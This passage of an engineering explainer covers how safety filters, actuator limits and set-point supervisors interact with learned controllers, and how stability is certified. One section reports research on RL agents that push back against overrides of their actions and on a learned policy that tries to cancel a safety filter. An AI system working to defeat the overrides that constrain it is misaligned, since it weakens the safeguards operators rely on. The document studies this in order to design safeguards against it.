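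A similar loss of information happens when software overrides a learner's commands. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe actions map to the same safe action, so they lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, which the paper calls action aliasing. Reinforcement learning often uses a critic, a network that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and improves the policy by following the critic's slope. An accurate critic gives aliased actions the same value, so its slope across them is zero and does not move the policy back towards the safe region.

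Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor held at a fixed state. Without the filter, 50 policy updates brought the action to the best safe choice. With the filter treated as part of the environment, the policy's action stayed outside the safe set, and the filter's corrected version was still not the best safe choice. Building the filter into the policy and differentiating through it doesn't restore the lost information, because the filter's derivative is zero in the directions it removes. In their experiments, aliasing harmed this version more, but with suitable remedies it matched or beat the version with the filter in the environment in a range of tasks.

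A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, for example

w × (requested action − applied action)²

where w is a weight that the designer chooses. If the limit is 80, a request for 90 now costs 100w and a request for 82 costs 4w, so the learner can tell which way to move. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties proportional to the correction often gave better agents than constant penalties or none, including in tests on quadrotor hardware.

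This works well for a filter, because the software has both the requested target and its replacement. It is harder with actuator saturation, because the controller accepts the target of 90 and the plant's log records it as the target in force. Only the actuator command is limited, so engineers have to infer the shortfall from a saturation signal or from the value at which the variable settled.

### Learners that push against an override

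A learned supervisor may also respond to an override by setting a more extreme target. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the response depends on the training algorithm. Some algorithms ignore changes made to the agent's actions, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduce reward.

*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, September 2026) combines a conventional controller with a learned policy in a simulated fixed-wing aircraft. The policy adjusts twelve parameters that estimate how the real aircraft differs from the model, and the controller uses them to correct its commands. A safety filter then changes the commands to the control surfaces when they would take the aircraft past its limits on attitude or rotation rate. The policy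 augments an inner controller and is not a set-point supervisor, because a separate guidance law chooses the targets.

The policy learns from the difference between the aircraft's actual tracking error and the error that a reference model predicts. In one variable, with e as the actual error, the relationship is roughly

de/dt = −a × e + m + d − h

Here a is the rate at which the baseline controller removes errors, m is the learned correction, d is the effect of the unknown differences, and h is the effect of what the filter removes. If the reference model leaves out h, the policy tries to cancel the filter's intervention as if it were another disturbance. It increases m, which increases the command. But the filter is already holding the command at a limit, so it removes the increase too, and h grows by as much as m did. The mismatch remains, so the policy keeps increasing m.

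Raguse and colleagues fix this with pseudo-control hedging, a technique that engineers originally developed for actuator saturation. They put the same −h into the reference model, so that it cancels when they take the difference:

d(e − eᵣ)/dt = −a × (e − eᵣ) + m + d

where eᵣ is the reference model's error. The policy then has only the unknown differences left to correct.

In the test flight, the guidance law commanded changes in course, altitude and speed. At about 35 and 65 seconds, following its commands would have taken the aircraft beyond its attitude limits, so the filter intervened. Without hedging, the learned parameters grew until they reached a bound the designers had imposed. Raguse and colleagues say this could degrade stability. With hedging, the learner did not compensate for the filter, and the aircraft followed its targets accurately whenever they were safe.

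This was one simulated scenario, and the study doesn't show how often a set-point supervisor would behave this way. But the behavior can arise in any learner that treats every shortfall as something to correct. The integrating supervisor, which had no neural network, did the same thing when its water target drifted to 33°F.

Hedging hides the filter's interventions from the learner, while a penalty counts them against it. Hedging suits a learner that estimates how the plant behaves, because the filter's interventions carry no information about the plant. But hedging gives the learner no reason to stop making requests that the filter will reject, so a penalty or a saturation signal is more useful for a supervisor whose job is to choose good requests. Both approaches require recording the applied command separately from the requested one.

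### Targets that nobody expects the plant to reach

Some learned systems send unreachable targets on purpose. In Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, a neural network controls ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 32 kg, by sending a target angle to each of its twelve joints. A proportional-derivative controller at each joint turns the target into a torque, or turning force:

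torque = 50 × (target angle − actual angle) − 0.1 × joint speed

with torque in newton-metres (Nm) and angles in radians. If a foot is pressing on the ground and the knee can't move, a target 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) beyond the knee's present angle produces 20 Nm. The leg never gets there, but it pushes. Hwangbo and colleagues explain that training teaches the policy to expect position errors and to use them to create forces.

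The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) states that the joints never reach their targets during the motion and that such policies in fact control torque. *End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) takes its training examples from a conventional controller that outputs torques, so it runs the joint formula backwards to find the target angle that would produce each torque.

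The joint controllers have no integral term, so these lasting errors don't cause integral windup, but the motors can still saturate. ANYmal's motors deliver at most 40 Nm. A stationary joint reaches that limit when its target is 0.8 radians away, so moving the target to 1.2 radians away adds no torque. The fastest policy used the maximum torque and ran at 1.5 metres per second, against a previous record of 1.2. Hwangbo and colleagues contrast this with layered controllers, whose upper modules don't account for the limits of lower ones and so may request motions that the robot can't carry out. They avoided the problem by training in a simulator that included a network fitted to the real actuators' responses. Policies trained with an idealised actuator or a hand-built actuator model couldn't take a single step on the real robot without falling.

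Using targets this way undermines the usual limits on them. Suppose a joint must stay below 0.6 radians, is now at 0.5, and needs 20 Nm to keep the robot upright. The policy has to send a target of 0.9. Clipping the target to 0.6 leaves only 5 Nm, and the robot may fall. Clipping also doesn't guarantee that the joint stays below 0.6. If the joint is at −0.2 and the target is a permitted 0.55, the controller applies 37.5 Nm, and the leg may swing past the limit before it stops.

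*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves its humanoid robot's targets unclipped. Instead, it penalises actual joint positions that exceed their limits during training, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. *SuperMimic* (October 2026) also uses the target as a stand-in for torque, and it reduces the weight of the joint-limit penalty from 10 to 2.

A designer can still cap effort before sending a target, by restricting how far the target can be from the present joint angle. The permitted range then moves with the joint. For a stationary ANYmal joint, a 40 Nm limit allows targets within 0.8 radians of the present angle. Enforcing limits on motion requires predicting that motion. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) treats the torque as the policy's real output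 and uses a safety filter to enforce limits on torque, joint position, speed and collisions. The filter eliminated violations on a robot arm. On a real H1 humanoid, whose policy had already been trained to respect the constraints, it reduced violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second.

A building supervisor could learn the same behaviour. If it is rewarded for cooling a crowded lobby quickly, training may find that a 40°F target brings the chiller to full power sooner than a 45°F target, whether or not the water ever reaches 40°F. The chiller's controller has an integral term that grows for as long as an unreachable target stands, so without anti-windup the chiller keeps running hard after the supervisor withdraws the target. A minimum target of 40°F would not prevent this.

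## Where does linear feedback analysis stop holding?

The limits on k, L and ε in the earlier examples come from linear analysis, which describes a plant with straight-line relationships. It rests on four assumptions:

- The process gain is constant, and the engineer knows its sign.
- No actuator reaches its limit.
- The plant stays close to the operating point at which the engineer measured its behaviour.
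- Responses add up. Doubling a disturbance doubles the response, and two disturbances together cause the sum of their separate responses.

Real plants only approximate these conditions. The approximation is usually good around a fixed set-point, because the inner loop keeps the plant there, but a supervisor moves the plant to new operating points. If the supervisor searches for the lowest cost or the highest output, the optimum will often be next to an actuator limit, at the peak of a curve, or at the load where a second machine has to start, and the conditions fail at all three.

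### Actuator limits

Take a plant that drifts away from its target unless something pushes it back, as a balancing robot does:

dx/dt = x + u

With the control law u = −2x, the system dx/dt = x + u becomes dx/dt = −x, so linear analysis predicts that x returns to zero from any starting value. Suppose the actuator can only deliver values of u between −1 and 1. If x starts at 0.9, the controller commands −1.8 and the actuator delivers −1, which still brings x down, slowly at first. If x starts at 1.1, the actuator also delivers −1, but x rises, reaching about 3 after three units of time.

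The plant recovers only if it starts between −1 and 1, a range called the region of attraction. No controller could enlarge this region here, because at x = 1 the actuator's full effort just balances the drift.

The choice of target determines how close the plant is to the edge of this region. The law u = r − 2x holds x at a target r and responds equally fast to small disturbances at every target. But holding x at 0.9 uses 90% of the actuator's range and leaves x only 0.1 from the edge at 1. A sudden push of 0.15 would then move x to 1.05, beyond recovery, while the same push at a target of zero would be harmless. Tests of the inner loop with small disturbances would give the same results at both targets.

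A chiller poses less risk, because its water temperature settles even when the controller can't respond. For plants that can run safely at a limit, Hauswirth and colleagues suggest letting the hardware enforce that limit, which saves the optimiser some computation.

### Limits on the target

Engineers might hope that a narrow range of permitted targets would also keep the outer loop stable. The fixed policy from the earlier stability example shows that it doesn't. With an update every T minutes, the inner loop covers 63% of the distance to each new target, and the steepest stable slope is 2.16. Give the policy a slope of 4 and clamp its targets to between −1 and 1:

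y(next) = 0.37 × y + 0.63 × clamp(−4y)

Without the clamp, each deviation is 2.16 times larger than the last and has the opposite sign. With the clamp, a deviation of 0.01 grows to about 0.47 in five updates and then stops growing. From then on, the target switches between −1 and 1 at every update, and y alternates between about 0.46 and −0.46.

A self-sustaining oscillation like this is a limit cycle. Once the clamp is active, the size of the oscillation depends on the permitted range and no longer on the slope. If the range were 40 to 52°F, six degrees either side of 46°F, the water would swing by about 2.8°F each way, even though every target was permitted. Initial deviations of 0.01 and 0.02 lead to the same oscillation, whereas in a linear system doubling the deviation would double the response.

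### When the process gain changes sign

The power from a solar panel rises with the panel's voltage up to a peak and then falls. Beyond the peak, the process gain is negative. A simple curve of this shape is

y = −(u − 5)²

where u is the actuator position and y is the measured variable. The peak is at u = 5, where y is zero. Suppose the inner controller uses integral action, so that du/dt = k × (r − y), and the supervisor sets the target r to −1. Two actuator positions would deliver this, 4 and 6.

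Only the first is stable. If u drifts from 4 to 4.1, y rises above the target and the controller lowers u again. If u drifts from 6 to 6.1, y falls to −1.21. The controller then raises u, which would increase y on the other side of the peak but here lowers it further. From any starting point below 6, u returns to 4, and from any point above 6 it grows without limit.

The table shows what happens as the target approaches the peak, with k set to 0.1 per minute.

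| Target | Stable position | Unstable position | Gap | Time constant near the stable position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 minutes |
| −0.25 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| −0.01 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 50 minutes |
| 0.5 | none | none | – | – |

Near the peak, the inner loop responds slowly, and a small disturbance can push it past the peak. The slow response also reduces the time-scale separation that the supervisor relies on. If the target is 0.5, which is above the peak value of y, the error never reaches zero. The controller keeps raising u until the actuator hits its limit, and y falls once u passes the peak.

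This failure can prevent a loop from recovering, whereas windup delays recovery. With the target at 0.5, the actuator moves from u = 4 to past 6 in about 27 minutes. If the supervisor restores the old target of −1 when u has reached 6.5, y is −2.25, which is still below the target, so the controller keeps raising u. To recover, the supervisor has to set a target worse than the present reading, such as −4. The controller then lowers u to 3, and a target of −1 is safe again. A learned policy is unlikely to do this unless its training included such failures.

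An optimiser that maximises y will move towards the peak, and will stop short only if its model includes the risk of going over. If a simulator put the peak at 0.05 when the real one is at zero, a policy trained in that simulator could learn a target that the plant can never reach.

### Finding a peak without knowing the sign

Extremum seeking finds such a peak without a model. It adds a small, regular wiggle to the input and checks whether the output rises and falls with it. At u = 4, raising u to 4.1 increases y from −1 to −0.81, so the peak must lie above u = 4. At u = 6, raising u to 6.1 lowers y to −1.21, so the peak must lie below u = 6.

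Hauswirth and colleagues show how little computation this takes. In the version for finding a maximum, the applied input is u + 2a × sin(ωt), and the controller multiplies the measured output by the same sine wave:

du/dt = (ε/a) × y × sin(ωt)

The part of y that doesn't follow the wiggle averages out over a cycle, leaving approximately ε times the slope of the curve, with the correct sign. In the example, u therefore drifts towards 5 from both sides.

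Extremum seeking dates from 1922, when the French engineer Maurice LeBlanc proposed it for electric railways (Oliveira, *Extremum Seeking Control*, 2026). In 2000, Krstic and Wang proved that under certain conditions it converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum that the designer can make as small as desired. *Extremum Seeking Control with Attenuated Steady-State Oscillations* (2020) describes the adjustable input as the reference, or set-point, of an existing system, so extremum seeking can act as a supervisor. It can also help an inner controller track a target when the sign of the gain is unknown. *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (2023) does this by letting the tracking error shift the phase of a fast oscillation.

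This method is slow because the wiggle has to be slow compared with the plant, and the search has to be slow compared with the wiggle. In the cooling-coil example, which has two lags of five minutes, a wiggle with a period of 31 minutes reaches the air a quarter of a cycle late. The product then averages to zero and gives no information about the slope. With a faster wiggle, the estimated slope has the wrong sign. A three-hour wiggle loses only about 9% of the slope, but finding the best target could then take a day or more.

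Even a slow search may settle away from the optimum. *Non-Uniqueness of Stationary Solutions in Extremum Seeking Control* (Trollberg and Jacobsen, 2018) shows that a plant with dynamics can have several points at which the search comes to rest, and gives a wastewater-treatment process as an example. The choice of integral gain can make essentially any of these points stable.

Classical schemes also keep oscillating after they reach the optimum. With several inputs, each needs its own frequency, chosen so that the signals don't interfere. This is why Hauswirth and colleagues consider the method mostly confined to plants with few inputs and few constraints. Oliveira describes newer versions that compensate for delays with a prediction, which requires an estimate of how sharply the curve bends.

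A plant owner with an imperfect model can use modifier adaptation, which corrects the model's slope at each step. Suppose the model's cost for a setting u is (u − 6)², which is lowest at u = 6, while the real cost is (u − 5)², which is lowest at u = 5. The real slope exceeds the model's by 2 at every u, so adding 2u to the model's cost moves its minimum to 5. The method doesn't require constantly varying the setting, but someone still has to measure the real slope, for example by trying two nearby settings.

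### Equipment that switches on and off

Luo and colleagues' cooling software set the number of chillers to run as well as their temperature targets. Starting or stopping a chiller changes the plant abruptly, and linear analysis can describe the plant only between these changes.

Suppose the water would settle at 48°F with one chiller running at full output and at 44°F with two, with a time constant of ten minutes in both cases. A rule starts the second chiller when the water reaches 47°F and stops it at 45°F. Each configuration is stable on its own, but the water never settles under this rule because each configuration drives it towards the temperature at which the rule switches to the other. The water takes 11 minutes to cool from 47 to 45°F and another 11 to warm up again, so the second chiller starts every 22 minutes. A wider band, from 44.5 to 47.5°F, would lengthen the cycle to 39 minutes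 but wouldn't end it.

This is milder than divergence, but it wears out machinery. It also affects what a supervisor learns from its data. A model that averages over the two configurations would predict 46°F with one and a half chillers running, a condition the plant can't hold.

### Constraints that take turns

A constraint is active when it determines the best operating point. The active constraint can change with the weather, and the right response to a disturbance may then change direction. For example, suppose a plant's pump can deliver 8 + 0.1w tonnes an hour, where w is the outdoor temperature in °C, because the liquid flows more easily when it's warm. The cooling system can handle 10 − 0.1w tonnes an hour. The plant's maximum output is the smaller of the two.

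Below 10°C, the pump limits throughput, and the best throughput target rises by 0.1 tonnes with each extra degree. Above 10°C, the cooling system limits throughput, and the best target falls by 0.1 tonnes with each extra degree. A linear policy fitted to winter data would set the target at 10 tonnes at 20°C, when the cooling system can handle only 8. This error can occur when no equipment has failed or changed, and the policy may have been correct on every day in its training data.

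Hauswirth and colleagues add that constraints differ in how much a violation matters. A power line can exceed its thermal limit for a while, but crossing certain voltage limits can make the grid collapse. Testing the average over time would therefore be acceptable for the thermal limit but dangerous for those voltage limits.

### Strongly coupled plants

In some plants, two actuators have almost the same effect on two measured variables:

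y₁ = u₁ + 0.98u₂

y₂ = 0.98u₁ + u₂

Raising both targets by one unit requires about half a unit from each actuator. Raising the first target by one unit and lowering the second by one requires +50 units from the first actuator and −50 from the second, because the actuators' opposing effects almost cancel out. The actuators would probably saturate in the second case, but separate limits on the two targets restrict both cases equally because the target changes are the same size.

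The calculation is also very sensitive to error in the coupling. If the true coupling is 0.99 instead of 0.98, the same actuator moves produce only half the requested change. If it is 1.01, they produce half the requested change in the wrong direction, so a 3% error reverses the sign of the gain. Rosenthal's distillation column comes close to this condition when its feed rate is low.

### What replaces linear analysis

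Engineers have several tools for nonlinear loops, and they offer different kinds of assurance.

| Tool | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linearisation | The plant returns from small enough deviations | How small they must be |
| Describing function | The approximate size and period of an oscillation | Whether the prediction is right |
| Lyapunov function | The plant returns from every state in a stated region | What happens outside it |
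| Sector bounds | The same, for any component whose output stays between two lines | Whether the true region is much larger |
| Integral quadratic constraints | The same, for a whole family of possible plants | Whether the real plant belongs to the family |

A describing function replaces a nonlinear component with an effective gain that depends on the size of the oscillation. In the clamped example, the policy has a slope of 4 for small deviations. When y swings between 0.46 and −0.46, the policy's targets are ±1, so its effective slope is 1/0.46, or 2.16. This slope is the stability limit, so the oscillation neither grows nor shrinks.

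The same idea works for a supervisor that moves its target at a fixed rate R, downwards while the air is too warm and upwards while it is too cold. For an oscillation of amplitude A, such an on-off rule has an effective gain of 4R/(πA). For the cooling coil, the stability limit was 2/T. Setting the two equal gives

A = 2RT/π

With R at 0.1°F per minute and T at five minutes, the method predicts a swing of 0.32°F each way and a period of 31 minutes. A slower rate shrinks the swing but never removes it. The exact period is about 2% longer, because the method treats the oscillation as a pure sine wave. This approximation works well when the plant smooths out sharp changes. In other cases the method can predict cycles that don't exist or miss real ones, so it doesn't prove stability.

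For the drifting plant with the limited actuator, the Lyapunov function V = x² proves stability. With u = −1 and x between 0.5 and 1, V changes at a rate of 2x(x − 1), which is negative. The rate reaches zero at x = 1, so the proof covers every state between −1 and 1, which is the whole region of attraction. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) calls a Lyapunov function global if it works for every possible state and local otherwise, so a plant like this one can only have a local Lyapunov function.

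It is much harder to find such a function when the controller is a neural network with thousands of weights. Sector bounds simplify the problem by replacing the exact shape of each nonlinear component with two lines that enclose it. For example, if the command to the limited actuator never exceeds ū, the actuator delivers between 1/ū of the command and all of it. The drifting plant needs an effective gain above 1, and the controller's gain is 2, so the loop is stable if 2/ū is above 1. Commands must therefore stay below 2, which means x must stay below 1, and this is again the exact region. If ū has no upper bound, the actuator might deliver almost none of the command, and the method can't prove stability.

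*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) bounds the activation function of every neuron in a network between two straight lines. For example, tanh, a common activation function, lies between lines through the origin with slopes of 0 and 1 for all inputs, but between slopes of 0.76 and 1 if the input stays within ±1. The method assumes a range for the inputs to the first layer, calculates the resulting ranges in later layers, and searches for a quadratic Lyapunov function that proves stability for every network within the bounds. It then checks that the certified region, an ellipse or its equivalent in more dimensions, keeps the inputs within the assumed range. A wider range leaves room for a larger region but loosens the bounds.

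Their second theorem also allows for uncertainty in the plant, such as delays or unmodelled motion. It represents the uncertainty with an integral quadratic constraint, which is an inequality that the uncertain component's input and output must satisfy when summed over time. The certificate holds for every component that satisfies the inequality, so an engineer who doesn't know the exact delay in a pipe can still get a proof, as long as the constraint covers the real delay.

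Yin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a network with two layers of 32 neurons held upright. The motor could deliver at most 0.7 Nm, enough to hold the pendulum still at angles up to about 72 degrees from vertical, but the certified region stayed within 42 degrees. Their other example was a car's steering, with four states (the variables needed to describe the system's condition at any moment).

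### How large a system can be certified

Newer methods train a second neural network as the Lyapunov function and then check it over a whole region. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) did this for a simplified quadrotor with six states. In 10,000 simulations, the neural controller stabilised more starting states than a standard linear controller. The certified region is often smaller than the region where the controller works. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), a controller that had to estimate a quadrotor's state from lidar readings also worked from most starting states that researchers tried outside the certified region. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports that its controller for a magnetically levitated iron ball, a system with three states, had a larger region of attraction than it guaranteed.

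Checking time rises steeply with the number of states. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* divides the region into boxes and splits any box in which its bounds are too loose. On one graphics processor, checking that the Lyapunov function decreases took 13 seconds for a four-state cart and pole, about eight minutes for a six-state quadrotor, and 9.5 hours for an eight-state robot arm. These proofs cover clipped commands and bounded disturbances. With disturbances, they guarantee only that the plant ends up near its target.

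*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) builds the Lyapunov function from neurons that divide the state space into regions, and the function is linear within each region. The program therefore only needs to check that the function is positive at the corners of each region, and it uses a separate search to check that the function decreases in between. It sends any violation it finds back to training as a counterexample. The largest system it certified was a ten-state epidemic model with no neural controller, which took 77 seconds. The largest with a neural controller was a four-state robot arm, which took 53 minutes. The paper also proves that checking functions of this kind is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

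*SCORE* (2026) certifies regions of attraction statistically instead of by formal proof. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample.

Most of these controllers drive actuators directly and hold one fixed operating point. To certify a supervisor, an engineer would have to treat the plant and all its existing controllers as the system. Seven PI loops, one for each target in the cooling trials, have at least 14 states, with a measured variable and an integral term per loop. This is already more than the eight-state arm has, even without counting pipes, rooms or anti-windup. Each new target also moves the operating point, so the plant's current state has to lie inside the region certified for the new target.

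Whether the method works also depends on the kind of supervisor. An engineer can bound the activations of a small policy network one by one. The method doesn't directly fit a search program whose choice jumps between distant candidates, and a language model is far too large for it. Even for a small network, daily retraining would require a new proof every day, and each proof for the eight-state arm would take more than a third of the day.

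## Why can a permitted target still break a constraint?

Engineers can rarely certify a whole plant together with its supervisor, so a simpler safeguard is to approve a range for each target and reject values outside it. Even when every target is within its range, the plant can break an outcome constraint if an inner loop overshoots its target, if two targets conflict, or if the supervisor picks a target because its model underestimates the danger.

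### Overshoot

Suppose a tank must stay below 29°C, so engineers cap its target at 28°C. Many inner loops swing past a new target before they settle. If the loop behaves like a weight on a spring with some friction, the overshoot as a fraction of the step is

overshoot = e^( −πD / √(1 − D²) )

where D is the damping ratio. At D = 0 the loop swings for ever, and at D = 1 it doesn't overshoot. At D = 0.5 the fraction is about 16%, so a step from 20 to 28°C peaks at 29.3°C. The tank stays above 29°C for about a fifth of a full swing and then settles at 28°C as intended.

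The highest safe target depends on the tank's starting temperature. From 26°C, a target of 28°C gives a peak of only 28.3°C. From 20°C, the highest safe target is 27.7°C, and after a shutdown that lets the tank cool to 10°C, it is 26.3°C. A fixed cap low enough for the 10°C start would be stricter than necessary on all other days.

A supervisor that reads the plant every few minutes may also miss the peak deviation from target. In one example from Rosenthal's distillation simulations, the actual peak was about 2.7 times the largest deviation in the five-minute readings.

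A plant can settle slightly past a limit when its target is set exactly at that limit. Rosenthal set both the target and the upper limit for the light product's purity at 99%. A safety check simulated the next 30 minutes under each proposed target and blocked the target if the simulated plant broke a limit. After some feed disturbances, the conventional controllers settled between 0.004 and 0.06 percentage points above 99%, so the check blocked even the correct target. Setting the target at the limit accounted for 534 of the 590 blocks. At one operating point, the purity exceeded the limit within six seconds of simulated time, and all 50 runs ended at the first decision because the check had no earlier accepted target to fall back on. Slightly over-pure product poses little danger, but a pressure target set exactly at a pressure limit would cause the same problem.

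Some settings never lead to a steady state, even though a steady-state model generally predicts one for any input. *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021) reports that some inputs to the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, made the plant oscillate or drift slowly until an alarm stopped it.

### Targets that conflict

Separate ranges for two targets permit every combination of the two, and some combinations may be unsafe. Chillers provide an example. Trane's *Condenser Water Control for RTHD and RTWD* requires the water leaving the condenser to stay at least 25°F warmer than the water leaving the evaporator, which is the chilled water. In the cooling trials of Luo and colleagues, the permitted ranges were 40 to 52°F for chilled water and 40 to 100°F for the cooling tower. Their chillers may have been other models,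 but the ranges show how a conflict arises. If the condenser warms the tower water by 10°F, three permitted pairs give these results:

| Chilled-water target | Tower-water target | Water leaving condenser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40°F | 55°F | 65°F | 25°F, just enough |
| 50°F | 70°F | 80°F | 30°F, enough |
| 50°F | 55°F | 65°F | 15°F, too little |

Each target in the last row is acceptable when paired with a different target. At a lower load, the condenser might warm the water by only 5°F, and then the pair in the first row fails too.

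The rule exists because every chiller needs a certain difference in refrigerant pressure between its condenser and evaporator, according to a Trane manual on ManualsOnline. The manual gives the example of an office building left empty over a cool autumn weekend, with the tower water at 40°F. When the chiller starts on a sunny Monday, a safety device may shut it down before the pressure difference builds up. Reducing the flow through the condenser warms the water leaving it and solves the problem, so the safe range for one target also depends on a third setting, the condenser flow.

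A supervisor that saves energy will tend to choose targets that make this conflict more likely. Luo and colleagues found that their software often chose colder condenser water than the building's rules did, because the chillers saved more energy than the extra the cooling towers used. Warmer chilled water also saves chiller energy, and both changes narrow the gap between the two water temperatures.

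Engineers can write the joint limits down as action constraints, but it is hard to get them all right. With four values for each continuous setting, the cooling plant had about ten million possible combinations, and the software typically generated about 100,000 after applying the action constraints. The two counts may not be based on the same set of values, but most combinations of individually permitted values were probably unacceptable. One outcome constraint compared a temperature with nested minimums and maximums of six other quantities. Facility managers had never had to state their limits so exactly, and several times the constraints contradicted each other and left the software with no permitted action.

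Another approach is to find out which pairs of targets the plant can reach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) does this for a simulated, strongly coupled distillation column by applying random constant inputs and letting the column settle for 50 time steps after each. Every pair of outputs recorded this way is reachable, at least under the test conditions.

The subordinate controller can also handle a target it can't reach. *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (2024) points out that an optimiser may send unreachable set-points because its nonlinear model differs from the controller's linear one. The paper's controller then goes to the reachable steady state closest to the set-point by a chosen measure of distance. The controller's constraints don't depend on the set-point, so even a large change in the set-point can't leave it without a solution.

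### Selection of model errors

A search program can check outcomes as well as targets, but only predicted outcomes. Suppose 1,000 candidate targets would all exceed a limit by two standard deviations of the model's prediction error. The program accepts a candidate if its predicted reading is within the limit, which requires the model to underestimate the reading by at least two standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens 2.3% of the time, so about 23 candidates appear safe. The program correctly rejects the rest and then chooses one of these, which would exceed the limit.

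A margin reduces the number of candidates that pass. The table also shows how the result changes if the errors are identical for all candidates, or if the actual errors are twice as large as modeled.

| Margin, in stated standard deviations | Expected number passing, independent errors | Chance that any pass, independent errors | Chance that any pass, identical errors | Expected number passing, errors twice as large |
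|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | almost 100% | 2.3% | 159 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 74% | 0.1% | 67 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.003% | 23 |

A supervisor that scores more candidates needs a larger margin. If 100,000 candidates were equally unsafe and their errors were independent, a margin of one standard deviation would let about 135 through. The cooling software used the same margin and scored up to 100,000 candidates. Its risk was probably much lower than this calculation implies, because many candidates would have been safe and similar candidates tend to have similar errors.

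Correlated errors make an unsafe choice less likely, but when one occurs, the filter offers no protection. If all 1,000 candidates share the same error, the expected number that pass is still 23, but either all of them pass or none do. A shared error may also last until someone retrains the model, so the program can repeat the mistake every five minutes.

The stated spread can easily be too small. The ten cooling networks had the same design and training data, but started with different weights and received the data in a different order. If the data contained no hot, humid days, all ten networks could make similar but wrong predictions for such a day.

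Unsafe candidates often appear to save the most because the limit prevents further savings. Raising the chilled-water temperature, for example, saves energy but eventually makes the building uncomfortable. Suppose 500 candidates are well inside the limit and another 500 exceed it by two standard deviations but use 5% less energy. Without a margin, about 11 of the unsafe candidates pass. They make up only 2% of the survivors, but the program picks one of them because they use the least energy. With a margin of one standard deviation, the chance that at least one unsafe candidate passes and is chosen is still about even. With a margin of two, it is below 2%.

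Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same effect for estimates of value. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. They recommend Bayesian methods to pull estimates towards what is typical. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the model predicts 44.5°F for a candidate, with a standard error of 1°F. If similar candidates usually give 47°F, also with a spread of 1°F, the combined estimate is 45.75°F, so the program should reject the candidate.

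### Margins tested on random data

Split conformal prediction can instead set the margin from data. It compares a model's predictions with real outcomes on held-out examples, then chooses a margin that covers the error in, say, 90% of them. The margin should cover the error about as often on new examples drawn at random from the same source, but this guarantee doesn't extend to an optimiser's targets, because an optimiser doesn't select them at random.

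*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a margin's coverage alone guarantees nothing about the optimiser's choices. In a version of its example, a plant has two settings, u and v, both between 0 and 1, and the true limit is u + v ≤ 1. The model has not learned that u matters and uses the limit v ≤ 1, so its error equals u. A margin of 0.9 covers the model's error in 90% of random settings and tightens its limit to v ≤ 0.1. If higher values of both settings save money, the optimiser picks u = 1 and v = 0.1, which breaks the true limit. Raising the margin to 0.99 increases the coverage to 99%, but the optimiser then picks u = 1 and v = 0.01, which still breaks the limit.

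In three simulated problems (a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network), the optimiser's choice broke the true constraint in 49%, 37% and 51% of cases when there was no margin. With a margin that covered about 90% of random inputs, the figures were 49%, 35% and 49%. In a second experiment on the reactor and the chemical plant, such margins covered only 17% of the chosen points in the worst run. In almost every run, they covered a larger share of points that were equally close to the limit but that the optimiser had not chosen, so closeness to the limit alone doesn't explain the failures.

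To remedy this, Thind and colleagues propose testing a margin on the optimiser's own choices. They fix the margin, solve 300 new problems and check each answer with the true simulator. To certify that at most 12% of choices break the constraint, they allow no more than 19 failures. When they later tested 22 certified margins on unseen problems, the worst failure rate was 5%. All eight rejected margins they tested had rates above 12%. Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator runs. The certificate covers only the model, the solver and the mix of problems in the test, and a 12% failure rate would be far too high for a limit that is dangerous to break.

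Another option is to restrict the search to regions covered by the training data. In a synthetic test, *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) found that optimising over one model of the whole space gave a point that badly violated the true constraint, because the training data were unevenly spread. Fitting small local models and keeping each step within their training data gave a feasible answer. Such restrictions can be demanding, though. When Thind and colleagues confined the optimiser to the region spanned by all the training data, even the least demanding version exceeded the largest budget they allowed the other methods.

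### Back-off margins

Even with a perfect model, a good optimiser will often run the plant at its limits. If cost keeps falling as the water gets warmer, the cheapest permitted temperature is the maximum. Luo and colleagues' software pushed a building's supply water to its limit of 45°F. One chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, so a target of 45°F gave a supply reading of only 43°F, and the software learned to set the chiller to 47°F instead. A cap of 45°F on the target would have blocked this saving. But if a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, the same target gives a supply reading of 47°F, which is over the limit, until the software adjusts. If the main sensor was the faulty one, the water was already over the limit when that sensor read 45°F.

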